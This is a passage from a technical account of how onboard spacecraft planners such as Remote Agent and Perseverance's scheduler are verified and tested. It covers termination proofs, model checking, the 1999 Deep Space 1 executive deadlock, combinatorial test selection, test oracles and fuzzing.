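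An earlier design of the planner included a step that was not guaranteed to finish. The planner has to work out when to start heating so that it ends on time, but heating takes longer when it is colder, so its duration depends on when it starts. Suppose heating takes 80 minutes from 8:30, 75 minutes from 8:45 and 70 minutes from 9:00. For a drive at 10:00, heating should start at 8:45. The earlier design searched for the start time with a root-finding algorithm, which repeatedly guesses at the solution of an equation and may never reach one. The engineers replaced the algorithm with a table of start times arranged by when heating must end. The planner now looks up 10:00 and finds 8:45, and every lookup takes the same short time.

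Reich and Chien report that this change allowed the team to prove that the planner terminates, by showing that the input limits the size of every part of the algorithm. The planner goes through a finite list of activities. For each one, it examines a finite number of timelines, which change value at a finite number of points. It never returns to an earlier activity, so it must reach the end of the list.

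Reich and Chien class this analysis as an informal method. It covers only the algorithm, so the flight program could still stall if, for example, another program never responded to a request. The analysis also doesn't set a time limit in seconds. They expected a run to take less than 30 seconds, with 60 as the hard estimate, but these figures also depend on how often more urgent tasks interrupt the planner.

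The team also decided against using a model it had built to predict how long each planning run would take. The model would have let the rover set aside only as much time as it needed, but the engineers judged that this gain did not justify the extra code and testing. The rover sets aside a fixed time for planning instead.

### What greedy placement gives up

A hypothetical example shows the drawback. A panorama and a cloud observation each need the rover's camera for an hour, and the camera is free from 10:00 to 12:00. The panorama has the higher priority and can run at any time in that period, but the cloud observation must start by 10:30.

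Suppose the planner always picks the earliest valid time. It places the panorama at 10:00, which keeps the camera busy until 11:00, so it drops the cloud observation. A full search would go back, move the panorama to 11:00 and fit in both.

The ground team could prevent this by giving the cloud observation the higher priority. But priority also determines which activity the planner keeps when time is short. If an earlier activity ran late and the camera became free only at 10:30, the planner would schedule the cloud observation first, ending at 11:30. It would then have to drop the panorama, which the scientists wanted more.

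People on Earth therefore do some of the work that the planner's search leaves out. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) notes that the ground team needs to be aware of the search order on particular sols (Martian days). *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype tool that simulates many ways a plan could play out and can help set the priorities. The operators also mark some activities as mandatory and, according to Rabideau and Benowitz, must make sure that the rover will have enough resources for all of them under normal conditions.

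In this design, a missing plan is usually a schedule that lacks an activity. A rover can often make up for that in a later cycle. For an orbit insertion, engineers would have to make sure the planner scheduled the engine burn before other activities could block it.

A proof of termination shows only that the planner will return an answer. The same proof would hold for a planner that always returned an empty schedule, or for one with a wrong number in its heating table. If heating from 8:45 took 90 minutes but the table listed a shorter time, the planner would finish just as quickly and schedule the drive for 10:00, when the motors would still be too cold. The engineers had to test for such errors.

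## Model checking, and the deadlock that testing missed

A model checker is a program that searches every state a model of a system can reach. Engineers write the model and a property that must always hold, such as "two tasks never use the camera at once". The checker either confirms the property for every reachable state or prints a sequence of steps that breaks it. This is especially useful for software that runs several tasks at the same time, because an error may appear only when the tasks take their steps in a particular order, and each test run tries only one order. An error of this kind stopped Remote Agent in flight.

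### Two tasks and one lock

Suppose tasks A and B share a camera. To keep them from using it together, a programmer adds a lock and has each task repeat three steps:

1. Read the lock, and go on only if it is free.
2. Mark the lock as taken and start using the camera.
3. Stop using the camera and mark the lock as free.

A state consists of each task's next step and whether the lock is free, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The checker begins with both tasks at step 1 and the lock free. It finds every state that one step by either task could produce, then does the same for each new state until no more appear. It reaches 13 of the 18 states, and in one of them both tasks are using the camera.

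The checker prints the steps that lead to this. A reads the lock and finds it free. Before A can take it, B reads the lock and also finds it free. A takes the lock and starts using the camera, and then B does the same.

The programmer can prevent this with a critical section, which is code that other tasks cannot interrupt. If steps 1 and 2 form one critical section, the model has only three reachable states: nobody is using the camera, A is using it, or B is. The checker has then proved that the model never lets both tasks use the camera at the same time. The proof applies to the real program only if the model includes everything relevant.

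Twenty such tasks with one lock have about 7 billion combinations, and adding a counter with 256 possible values would multiply that by 256. Computer scientists call this growth state explosion. A checker can skip some work, for instance when two steps affect unrelated data, so their order makes no difference. Engineers usually also have to shrink the model by leaving out details or limiting the number of tasks.

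### The 1997 analysis of the executive

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the SPIN model checker to part of Remote Agent's executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight.

The executive ran many tasks at once, and two of them might need opposite conditions, such as the camera on and the camera off. Each task therefore had to use a shared table to lock the conditions it needed. A monitoring task called the daemon compared this table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on it. The daemon slept until the table or the database changed.

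The group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model that covered operations on the lock table and only a few tasks and conditions. They checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked condition stops when that condition fails. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in different versions of the model and took at most 20 seconds.

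The work exposed five errors. One only made some code run twice, but the other four arose when tasks took their steps in an unexpected order. For example, the daemon could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release itself against such an interruption.

Another error could leave the daemon asleep after a failure. The daemon would check the table, find nothing wrong, and confirm that nothing had changed in the meantime. If a condition failed after that confirmation but before the daemon went to sleep, the signal came too early to wake it. The group suggested putting the final test and the start of the sleep in one critical section.

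Remote Agent's programmers said that other methods would probably not have found these errors. The model took about 12 person-weeks to build, and the checking took another week. The group had no proof that their simplified model preserved every error in the real code, so they may have missed some, but every error they found was also present there.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday, 17 May 1999. Bernard and colleagues report that the planner's first plan was correct, although the search for it differed from the one in rehearsal because the spacecraft held a different file of asteroid targets. The executive carried out the plan, handled a simulated camera fault, obtained a new plan and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, it became clear that the executive had not sent the expected command to stop thrusting.

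The rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. Controllers sent the executive low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment, which had met about 70 percent of its objectives. By late afternoon, the team had traced the fault to a deadlock between two of the executive's threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. Each thread was waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

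One of the threads, here called A, waited for event 1 and later signalled event 2. The other, B, waited for event 2 and signalled event 1. A counter recorded how often event 1 had occurred, so that A would not miss an event while it was busy. Before waiting, A compared the counter with the value it had saved earlier, and it waited only if the two were equal. Suppose both stand at 4:

1. A compares the two values and finds them equal, so its next step is to wait for event 1.
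2. Before A starts waiting, the processor switches to B.
3. B signals event 1. The counter rises to 5, and the signal wakes every thread that is waiting for event 1. At this moment there are none.
4. B continues until it needs event 2, and waits.
5. The processor switches back to A, which starts waiting for event 1 without looking at the counter again.
6. A cannot signal event 2 until event 1 occurs, and B cannot signal event 1 until event 2 occurs.

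The deadlock could occur only if B's signal fell in the short gap between A's test and A's wait. With a slightly earlier signal, A would have found a 5 and skipped the wait, and a slightly later one would have woken A. A critical section around the test and the wait would have prevented B from signalling between them.

Nayak and colleagues note that the same two threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Havelund and colleagues add that the error never appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests on JPL's flight testbed. The testers did not control the order in which threads ran. That order depends on the operating system and whatever else is running, so a deadlock that is very rare on a testbed may be more likely on the spacecraft.

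The planner had delivered a correct plan, but the executive stopped carrying it out. Replanning could not have helped, because the executive was also responsible for requesting new plans. Deep Space 1 was unharmed, but a powerful engine that kept firing during an orbit insertion could put a spacecraft on the wrong path within minutes. The designers had prepared for such a failure by letting ground controllers or the spacecraft's fault protection shut down all of Remote Agent with a single command.

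The team quickly wrote a repair, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because there was too little time to test it. The project judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur during a new six-hour scenario, which ran on Friday and met the remaining objectives. That judgement relied on the same ground runs that had failed to reveal the deadlock. The team's better protection was a contingency procedure it had written and tested in case the deadlock recurred.

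### A weekend search for the same error

The Ames group heard about the failure and offered to help. On Friday, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see "how long it would take for formal methods to come up with it". Formal methods are mathematical ways of analysing software, including model checking. The group set itself a deadline of Monday, when the Remote Agent team would return from mission control.

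Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday, they passed these to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the colleagues had written a small model in Java, which a tool named Java PathFinder translated for SPIN. SPIN found a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had stopped Remote Agent five days earlier.

The group began the search knowing that the failure involved an exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process. Members on both sides also recognised the pattern from 1997, when the daemon had the same gap between a test and a wait. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this recognition did much to narrow the search. The experiment is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the error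 by checking the whole executive before flight.

The event counter could grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states, so the weekend model made it count 0, 1, 2 and then start again at 0. This is risky because after three signals the counter has the same value as if none had arrived. The group later built a tool that replaces the counter with true-or-false statements, such as "the saved value equals the counter". If that statement is true and the counter goes up, the statement becomes false. When the current information does not determine whether a statement becomes true or false, the checker tries both. The resulting model may produce false alarms, but it does not hide errors in the original program.

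The 1997 analysis did not cover the faulty code, because programmers wrote it after the analysis ended. The group had also been evaluating the method rather than approving Remote Agent for flight, and lacked the resources to check the whole executive. Repairing the daemon therefore did not prevent the same mistake elsewhere.

Bernard and colleagues recommended that future missions use formal methods to check the general-purpose engines thoroughly. They had chosen their own tests to exercise the domain models, so the tests covered the engines only as a side effect. Formal checking is expensive, but missions that reuse an engine can share the cost.

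### Checking the planner's domain model

Checking a domain model means answering the entailment question for it. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes an early attempt from 1998, in which Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried SPIN and two other model checkers on simple models written for HSTS, the system behind Remote Agent's planner. They examined whether the checkers could express the models, whether forbidden states were unreachable, and whether required states would eventually occur. Their models left out continuous quantities.

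Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, added timing to the models being checked. UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. They translated each timeline into an automaton and each of its possible values into a state. For example, if collecting a rock takes between 3 and 9 units of time, a clock starts at zero when the rover enters that state, and the rover must leave the state when the clock reads between 3 and 9.

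Their example had a rover with four possible values and a rock with two. UPPAAL checked whether the rock could end up with the rover, found that it could, and printed the steps: the rover goes to the rock, collects it and heads back. Those steps are also a plan, so the checker can serve as a second planner. If it finds a plan for a problem the real planner failed to solve, engineers know that the planner missed a plan that existed.

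Engineers can also use the same translation to find constraints they have forgotten, such as by checking whether the model lets two activities overlap when they never should. But the method worked only for models of limited size. Khatib and colleagues judged complete planning models "much too complex for a complete translation" and proposed building simplified versions. Their rover example shows that the translation works, but it provides no evidence about the model that flew on Deep Space 1.

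Later teams used SPIN to look for undesirable plans that a domain model allowed, and corrected the model whenever they found one. Cesta and colleagues point out that this work did not cover properties involving exact times, or plans with flexible times.

A model checker can give misleading results even when it completes its search. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, warn that a checker may report violations that no sound planner would produce. For example, it might find a sequence that drains the battery and leaves the rover unable to reach any of its goals. A planner would never deliver this sequence, because it delivers only plans that achieve the goals. Including the goals in the check avoids such false alarms. A checker can also pass a faulty model. The property "whenever the rover drives, its arm is stowed" holds in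 a model where a typing error prevents the rover from driving at all.

### Checking finished plans

A checker has much less to search when it checks one finished plan instead of every plan a model allows. Cesta and colleagues did this for MrSPOCK, a planner that the European Space Agency was testing on the ground for its Mars Express orbiter. MrSPOCK drafted long-term plans, which people then refined. Among other rules, science observations had to take place near the orbit's closest point to Mars, maintenance at the farthest point, and communication only when a ground station was visible.

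Their software translated the domain model and the plan into automata and added an observer automaton that moves to an error state if the plan breaks a rule. They checked plans that covered one to ten days and contained 45 to 335 tasks. UPPAAL was faster than NuSMV, the other checker they tried.

The check revealed a serious error that nobody had noticed. MrSPOCK was supposed to leave two to five orbits between maintenance periods, but a bug in its optimisation step let it break this rule. The rule was not in the domain model, because the developers had left it to a separate part of the program, so the faulty plans would have passed any check based on the model alone. The team found the bug because they had also checked the plans against requirements outside the model, and they fixed it by changing some settings.

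Plans with flexible times, like Remote Agent's, are harder to check because the executive can choose only some of the times, while others depend on the spacecraft. Suppose an instrument takes between 120 and 125 seconds to warm up. If a cover has to open within 10 seconds after the warm-up ends, the executive can wait for the end and then open it. If the cover has to open exactly 10 seconds before the end, the executive must open it between 110 and 115 seconds after the warm-up starts, when the exact end time is not yet known. The plan is therefore unusable, even though a suitable opening time exists for every possible warm-up length.

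A plan is dynamically controllable if the executive can always satisfy the plan's constraints knowing only what has happened so far. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans*, treat this as a game in which the executive chooses when some events happen and the environment chooses when the rest do. A version of UPPAAL searches for a strategy that satisfies the constraints whatever the environment does. If it finds one, the plan is dynamically controllable, and the executive can use the strategy to decide when to act.

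They tried this on a simulated mission modelled on Mars Express, with three to five timelines, plans of three to ten days, and up to 10 seconds of uncertainty in how long each instrument activity took. The largest model had about 600 automaton states. UPPAAL verified the plans in every configuration, and the slowest check of controllability took 8.2 seconds on a 3.5-gigahertz workstation. Since the plans passed, the experiment measured the method's speed but not how well it detects bad plans. If run time depended only on clock speed, the same check would take more than three and a half minutes on Perseverance's much slower processor, several times longer than a run of the rover's planner.

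### Whether the effort is worthwhile

Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, asks whether formal methods are a boon or a bane. The first argument for them is that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove that none remain. Chien cites surveys of defects remaining in software after release, which range from 0.1 per thousand lines for the space shuttle's heavily checked avionics to 1.4 in a broad survey, and higher for military systems. Perseverance's planner has about 56,000 lines, so it would contain about 6 defects at the shuttle's rate or 78 at the broad survey's rate, although rates from other kinds of software are only a rough guide.

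Model checkers are difficult to use. Engineers have to write formal descriptions of the planner's model, its algorithm and the conditions to check, and a mistake in any of these can make the result worthless. Spacecraft models combine geometry, continuous resources and several scales of time, which checkers handle poorly. A complete search may be too large to finish, and a partial one can miss errors, as testing can. The work also requires rare skills. For example, world-class experts carried out the SPIN analysis of critical code for the Mars rover Curiosity.

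Most missions have made little use of formal methods. Chien reports that tests and human reviews made up most of the effort on every autonomous system surveyed. Most teams otherwise used only static analysers, which scan code for common mistakes without running it. The same was true of Perseverance's planner as engineers prepared it for use. Chien still expects formal methods to be essential in future, because the number of tests needed grows too fast as software becomes more complex.

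In the Remote Agent work, model checking found real errors that thousands of runs had missed or would probably have missed, but it covered only small pieces of code and took considerable labour. Modelling Perseverance's planner would take about 220 person-weeks, or more than four years of one person's work, if it took as long per line as modelling the executive did in 1997. Automatic translation can remove much of that labour. The tool for MrSPOCK produced its models in minutes, while Cesta and colleagues estimated that people would need weeks or months. Translation doesn't prevent state explosion, however, so engineers would still have to choose which parts of a planner to check. Code that coordinates several tasks is a good candidate because it can be short and testing covers it badly.

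Engineers also have to trust the checker, which is itself a complex program. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) addresses this problem for planning in general. Its method translates a planning problem into timed automata and runs a model checker on them. If the checker reports that no plan exists, a separate program examines the evidence for that result. Researchers have proved both the translation and this second program correct with a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

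Such a certificate could help with both kinds of planner failure. When a planner runs out of time, the certificate would show that the cause was impossible goals rather than a slow search. It could also resolve the entailment question for a requirement by showing that no plan breaks that requirement, if the model is small enough for the checker to finish.

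## How the Remote Agent planner was tested

Model checking covered only small parts of Remote Agent, so confidence in its planner had to come mainly from tests. Testers gave the planner sample problems, then checked whether it delivered a plan in time and whether the plan was correct. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if every test succeeded, and the tests were a representative sample of the plans the planner could produce, they could trust the planner on other problems. But nobody knew how to measure whether a sample of planning problems was representative, and several of the campaign's problems stemmed from this.

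### Thirty billion combinations

Testers of conventional flight software can try to exercise every path through the program. Remote Agent had to respond to an immense number of situations, so Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) ruled out this approach in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*. The planner's testers instead treated it as a black box, choosing tests based on its possible inputs rather than its code.

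The testers described each planning problem with 20 parameters. Some set the spacecraft's starting state, such as the direction it faced and whether the camera was healthy. Others set the goals, such as how many asteroids to photograph in each navigation window (the period reserved for taking pictures to work out the spacecraft's position). The rest included the plan's start time, the length of turns, and the seed for the random numbers used to make some choices in the search.

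Several of these parameters had a huge or unlimited range, so a test engineer picked a few values for each. Where the engineer suspected that the planner's behaviour would change at certain values, the engineer chose those. Otherwise, the engineer chose a high, a middle and a low value. There were ten values for start time and six for turn length, ranging from 30 seconds to 20 minutes. The chosen values still allowed about 30.6 billion combinations, and the team completed about ten cases per working day.

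Some combinations could never occur. For example, plans for a 12-hour trial scenario never included thrusting. A plan that started partway through a planning period could only follow a failure, so it had to begin from one of the executive's four idle states. The team sorted the legal combinations into three groups and had a program generate tests for each.

### Choosing a few hundred cases

The team's main method, all-pairs selection, relies on the idea that most bugs depend on only one or two inputs. It requires every value of each parameter to appear with every value of every other parameter in at least one test. The tested values form 2,498 such pairs, but one test with 20 parameters covers 190 of them. Without the rules about legal combinations, the smallest possible set would have 60 tests, because the ten values for start time and six for the thrust goals form 60 pairs, and each test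 can cover only one of those.

Three of the real parameters are enough to show how this works. The spacecraft can start out facing Earth, an asteroid or the direction for thrusting. The executive's latency, a setting that controls the minimum length of activities, can be 1, 4 or 10. The camera switch can be off or ready. Testing everything would take 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases, but nine cover all the pairs. Each cell in this table is one test and gives the position of the camera switch:

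| Direction at the start | Latency 1 | Latency 4 | Latency 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | off | ready | off |
| Asteroid | ready | off | off |
| Thrust direction | off | off | ready |

Every row and every column contains both switch positions, so the tests cover every pair of values. If the planner fails whenever the spacecraft starts out facing an asteroid with the camera ready, the test with latency 1 in the asteroid row reveals the bug. But if the failure also requires a latency of 10, all nine tests pass and the bug goes undetected.

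All-pairs selection has a practical drawback. Each case differs from the normal scenario in several ways, so when the planner fails, it is hard to tell which difference was to blame. The team therefore built another set by the all-values method, which starts from a baseline problem that the planner is known to solve and changes one parameter at a time. If parameter *i* has *v*ᵢ values, the number of cases is

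1 + Σ(*v*ᵢ − 1)

For the three parameters above, this gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 tests. If the baseline is Earth, latency 1 and camera off, these tests miss even the simpler asteroid bug, because none of them changes both the direction and the switch. But if one fails, the changed value must be responsible. When an all-pairs case failed and contained a value that had also caused an all-values failure, the analysts assumed the same cause. They investigated further only if the case still failed after the programmers fixed that bug.

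The program generated 126 all-pairs cases and 119 all-values cases, and the team added 22 to test the planner's interfaces with other software. These add up to 267. Smith and colleagues give a total of 289, which is 22 higher, so they may have counted the interface cases twice. Bernard and colleagues put the number at about 269 and report that the team repeated the tests on six releases of the software.

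Nearly all of these tests ran on Unix workstations. This was possible because the planner takes in a problem and returns a plan, and depends little on what other programs are doing at the time. The team repeated a batch of 54 tests on a faster computer related to the flight computer to confirm that the planner behaved the same way there. The testbeds most like the spacecraft were in such demand that the whole Remote Agent team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

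### Deciding automatically whether a plan is correct

The team had hundreds of plans to judge in every round, so it needed test oracles, programs that decide whether a result is right. The oracle for missing plans simply passed a case if a plan arrived within the time limit.

To detect wrong plans, the test oracle compared plans with the domain model. This comparison can expose only faults in the planning engine, so the team also checked plans against its separate requirements in first-order logic, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed.

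Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (1999), explain how the checking program worked. It loaded a plan's activities into a database and turned each constraint into a query. One constraint in the domain model concerned the ion engine's schedule, which consisted of thrust segments and idle segments. Each idle segment had to come directly after one thrust segment and directly before another. The program checked the two halves separately, so that a failure would show which half the plan had broken. In logical notation, the half about what comes afterwards is

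∀x [ Idle(x) → ∃y ( Thrust(y) ∧ Meets(x, y) ) ]

Every idle segment in the plan must be followed by a thrust segment that starts at the exact moment the idle segment ends. If the engine is idle from 10:00 to 12:00 and a thrust segment starts at 12:00, the plan passes. If the next thrust segment starts at 12:05, the program reports an anomaly.

The model contained more than 200 timing constraints, and the checker took about two minutes to verify a typical plan. A plan with no idle segments satisfies the formula above without testing anything, so the checker reported such empty passes separately. Each plan also recorded which constraints had led the planner to include each activity. The checker compared this record with its own findings, which could reveal mistakes in the checker as well as the planner. Feather also planted errors in good plans to see whether the checker would catch them.

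Smith also used the program to test the model. The planner's language could not express some simple rules, so the modellers had broken each of these rules into several constraints meant to have the same effect together. If they had done this badly, a plan could obey every constraint and still break the rule. The database language was less restricted, so Smith wrote some of the original rules as single queries and checked the finished plans against them. These checks covered only rules that somebody had thought to write down.

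### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the known bugs by type and by how the team had found them. The category "other ways" includes bugs found through interface tests or by chance during development.

| Type of bug | Found by all-values | Added by all-pairs | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
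| Search engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Together, the all-values and all-pairs test sets found 74 (88 percent) of the 84 bugs that led to wrong or missing plans, but only 55 (50 percent) of the 109 bugs in the interfaces and the search engine. The parameters described planning problems, so the tests exercised the domain model well but reached the rest of the software only incidentally.

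Changing one value at a time exposed most of the bugs. Smith and colleagues suggest that many bugs appear under several different combinations of inputs, so trying every value once is likely to trigger them. They expected tests covering every triple of values to find even fewer new bugs than the all-pairs tests had.

But all-pairs testing added 12 of the 32 missing-plan bugs that the two test sets found (38 percent), and only 5 of the 42 wrong-plan bugs (12 percent). If both types were equally likely to need more than one changed value, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. Smith and colleagues plausibly suggest that a planner often runs out of time because several constraints interact, while a single bad value is more likely to be enough to produce a wrong plan. Alternatively, the all-pairs problems may have been harder overall, because each contained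 several unusual values whose combined effect could have slowed the search even if no particular pair was at fault. Either way, testing one change at a time gives a better idea of how often a planner will produce a wrong plan than of how often it will run out of time.

The table has two weaknesses. It lists 57 bugs in the search engine, but Bernard and colleagues say that fewer than a tenth of the planner's 233 problem reports, at most 23, concerned the engine. The two groups presumably classified engine and model bugs differently. The table also lists only one missing-plan bug that the selected tests did not find, but it seems to leave out 22 further planner problems that Nayak and colleagues say were found outside formal testing in 1999. The vast majority of these were failures to find a plan in time. If nearly all of them belong in the table, the selected tests found only about 60 percent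 of the missing-plan bugs, not 97 percent.

All of these percentages refer only to bugs that somebody found. To estimate how many remained, Smith and colleagues suggested planting bugs in the software and counting how many the tests detected.

### The scenario changes shortly before flight

The team could not test every set of goals, so it concentrated on small variations of the scenarios it expected to fly. The main scenario lasted six days. In March 1999, less than three months before the experiment, the Deep Space 1 project asked the team to leave the camera on, because of temperature concerns, and to limit thrusting to about 12 hours. The team had to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one, dropping five goals and moving others. Its large collection of tests was still based on the six-day scenario, which would no longer fly.

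Smith and colleagues write that the new scenario exposed no new bugs but caused new convergence failures. The account by Nayak and colleagues helps to reconcile these statements. In most of the late problems, the planner worked as designed but searched too slowly. A programmer might not call this a bug, but the spacecraft would still have had no plan.

The compressed schedule was only one of the causes. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some real turns could take more than an hour. If the range of test values is too narrow, no method of combining them can cover the missing cases. The DART team later made a similar mistake with its simulated GPS receiver.

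Another problem depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next navigation window opened, and how long the spacecraft needed to turn from its thrust direction to the first asteroid. Nayak and colleagues say that an equation relating these three quantities would show exactly which cases are difficult. For example, if the start-up and the turn both had to fit in before the window opened, the planner would struggle when their durations added up to almost exactly the time available. Testing high, middle and low values for each quantity would probably miss that narrow band, and testing every combination of those values might miss it too. Both sets of tests missed the problem, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software.

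By then, fixing a problem was risky because every code change required another round of testing. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve each change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. When the board left a bug in place, the team tried to avoid triggering it by restricting the scenario.

To deal with the slow searches, the team designed the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful interactions, no matter when a failure might force the planner to start again. The team then had to check that this had worked, since a new plan might have to start at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days.

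This time, the testers used their knowledge of the domain model to work out by hand at which start times the structure of the plan would change. For instance, a plan that starts just before a navigation window might include pictures that a plan starting just after it would leave out. They identified 25 such boundaries and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two new bugs and led to the estimate that the planner would find no plan at 0.5 percent of possible start times.

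The 0.5 percent estimate is the closest the campaign came to a measured failure rate. But 88 tests can represent 172,800 start times only if the testers found every boundary and the planner always behaves the same way between neighbouring boundaries. The estimate also applies to only one set of goals. The planner succeeded in flight, but the spacecraft carried a different asteroid file, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem that the estimate did not strictly cover.

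### Where the labour went

The team received a new release of the software every six to eight weeks and spent about 5.6 work-weeks testing the planner each time. Running the tests took 0.1 work-weeks (about half a day). Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took 3.0 work-weeks, reviewing the oracles' output took 1.5, and filing new bug reports and confirming old repairs took 0.5 each.

Testers had to make most of the updates because other people kept changing the planner's inputs. At least one input format changed with every release, sometimes without notice. If the testers missed a change, the planner received a different problem from the one they had intended, and a test case could pass when it should have failed. The testers usually took only a day or two to make corrections, but longer to discover that they were needed.

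Missing plans also took longer to investigate than wrong ones. The oracle identified the faulty part of a wrong plan, and analysts needed two or three days per round to review such cases. When there was no plan, they had only the record of the search, which they checked for excessive backtracking or compared with a similar search that had succeeded. This took eight to ten days. If 50 cases ended without a plan, the cause could be anywhere from one bug to 50.

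Smith and colleagues calculated that 140 parameters would be enough to describe any set of goals with up to three goals of each type. All-pairs selection would then need 175 cases with three values per parameter, or 337 with five, which is close to the number the team ran. This would have made the tests less dependent on one scenario. But many of the generated goal sets would be impossible to achieve, and deciding whether a set is impossible can be as hard as planning. For each impossible set left in the tests, the planner would produce no plan, and an analyst would have to find out why.

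The tests gave the Deep Space 1 managers enough confidence to approve the experiment, and the planner showed no faults in flight. But Smith and colleagues conclude that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability".

### How many inputs does a fault depend on?

Smith and colleagues did not know how many bugs depend on three or more parameters. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied this question using records of other software. For each reported failure, they counted the conditions that had to hold at the same time to trigger it. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example of a failure that depends on two conditions, in a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute.

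Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97 percent of those flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also found the same pattern, in which each additional condition accounts for fewer failures, in 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data system.

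They concluded that testing every combination of four to six parameters could come close to testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page the US standards institute updated in 2024, gives the same advice and warns that testing pairs is not enough. If we ignore the rules about legal combinations, covering every triple of the Remote Agent parameters would take at least 360 tests, every group of four at least 1,800, and every group of six at least 21,600. Computers could run and check that many, but people would still have to find out why the planner failed.

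This result may not fully apply to planners. The records contain only failures that somebody noticed and understood, so a fault that needs eight conditions might exist but not yet have caused a failure. Most planner inputs are also continuous, and Kuhn and colleagues assume that testers can divide a continuous range into classes within which the software behaves alike. The ion engine problem involved only three quantities, well below their limit of six, but a tester would have needed the equation to find the boundaries between classes. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events, and the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent's executive in flight was a fault of that type.

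### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program's possible behaviour a set of tests exercises. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure for planners and suggested several. A tester could count how many of the domain model's constraints the tests had used, and in how many different ways. Or the tester could analyse which goals compete with each other and test each type of conflict. If two types of goal both use power, for example, the tests should include too many goals of one type, too many of the other, and a mixture. Muscettola was developing a method to choose start times from the slack in a plan, as the team had done by hand for the 88 boundary tests.

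Feather and Smith's checking program already reported which constraints each plan had exercised. Such a report can show which constraints no test has exercised, but not which goals and starting state would exercise them.

More recently, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, tested learned policies, which are neural networks that map the current state directly to the next action without searching for a whole plan. They generated starting states and kept a new one only if it contained a fact, or a pair of facts, that had not appeared in any earlier test. This resembles all-pairs selection, but it applies to the contents of a state.

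The novelty rule had little effect on the proportion of tests that found a bug, but it usually spread the bugs over more regions, which are groups of failing states connected by single actions. In a benchmark about storing crates, the average number of regions where the policy failed to reach a reachable goal rose from 1.1 to 7.1. In one about satellites taking images, it rose only from 4.4 to 5.2. Counting failed tests would not have shown this benefit, since a hundred failures in one region may all have the same cause.

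### Searching for failures

The Remote Agent team chose its test cases before running any of them. A fuzzer instead generates tests by repeatedly making random changes to existing ones, and it can use earlier results to choose the next ones. Steinmetz and colleagues started from problems that the policy they were testing could solve. Their fuzzer took random walks of up to five actions from states it had already collected, and it could favour actions leading to states from which the policy needed a long plan.

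In the satellite benchmark, the policy failed to reach an achievable goal from 16.9 percent of the test states without this preference and from 85.7 percent with it. These results show that a policy can solve a problem from its normal starting point and still fail from many nearby states. They don't estimate how often the policy would fail in use, because the fuzzer was meant to find failures. A planner that searches may be less fragile, but the Remote Agent team had also concentrated its tests around a baseline that worked.

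Steinmetz and colleagues count a failure as a bug only if a different policy could have done better. This addresses the problem Smith and colleagues had foreseen with impossible goals, but the oracle must now show that a better plan exists, which is itself a planning problem. In some benchmarks this is easy. If every action can be undone and the original problem has a solution, every state the fuzzer reaches has one too, because it is always possible to go back. This reasoning rarely applies to spacecraft, which cannot recover spent fuel or a missed flyby. In the other benchmarks, the researchers searched for a better plan and accepted that they would miss some bugs. Useful results took hours even on these small problems.

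Metamorphic testing avoids much of that search by comparing a program's answers to two related problems, so the tester doesn't need to know the best plan. For example, a planner might find a plan for a rover whose battery holds 300 watt-hours, then run out of time on the same problem with 350 watt-hours. If extra charge can do no harm, the first plan would still work, so the planner has missed a valid plan.

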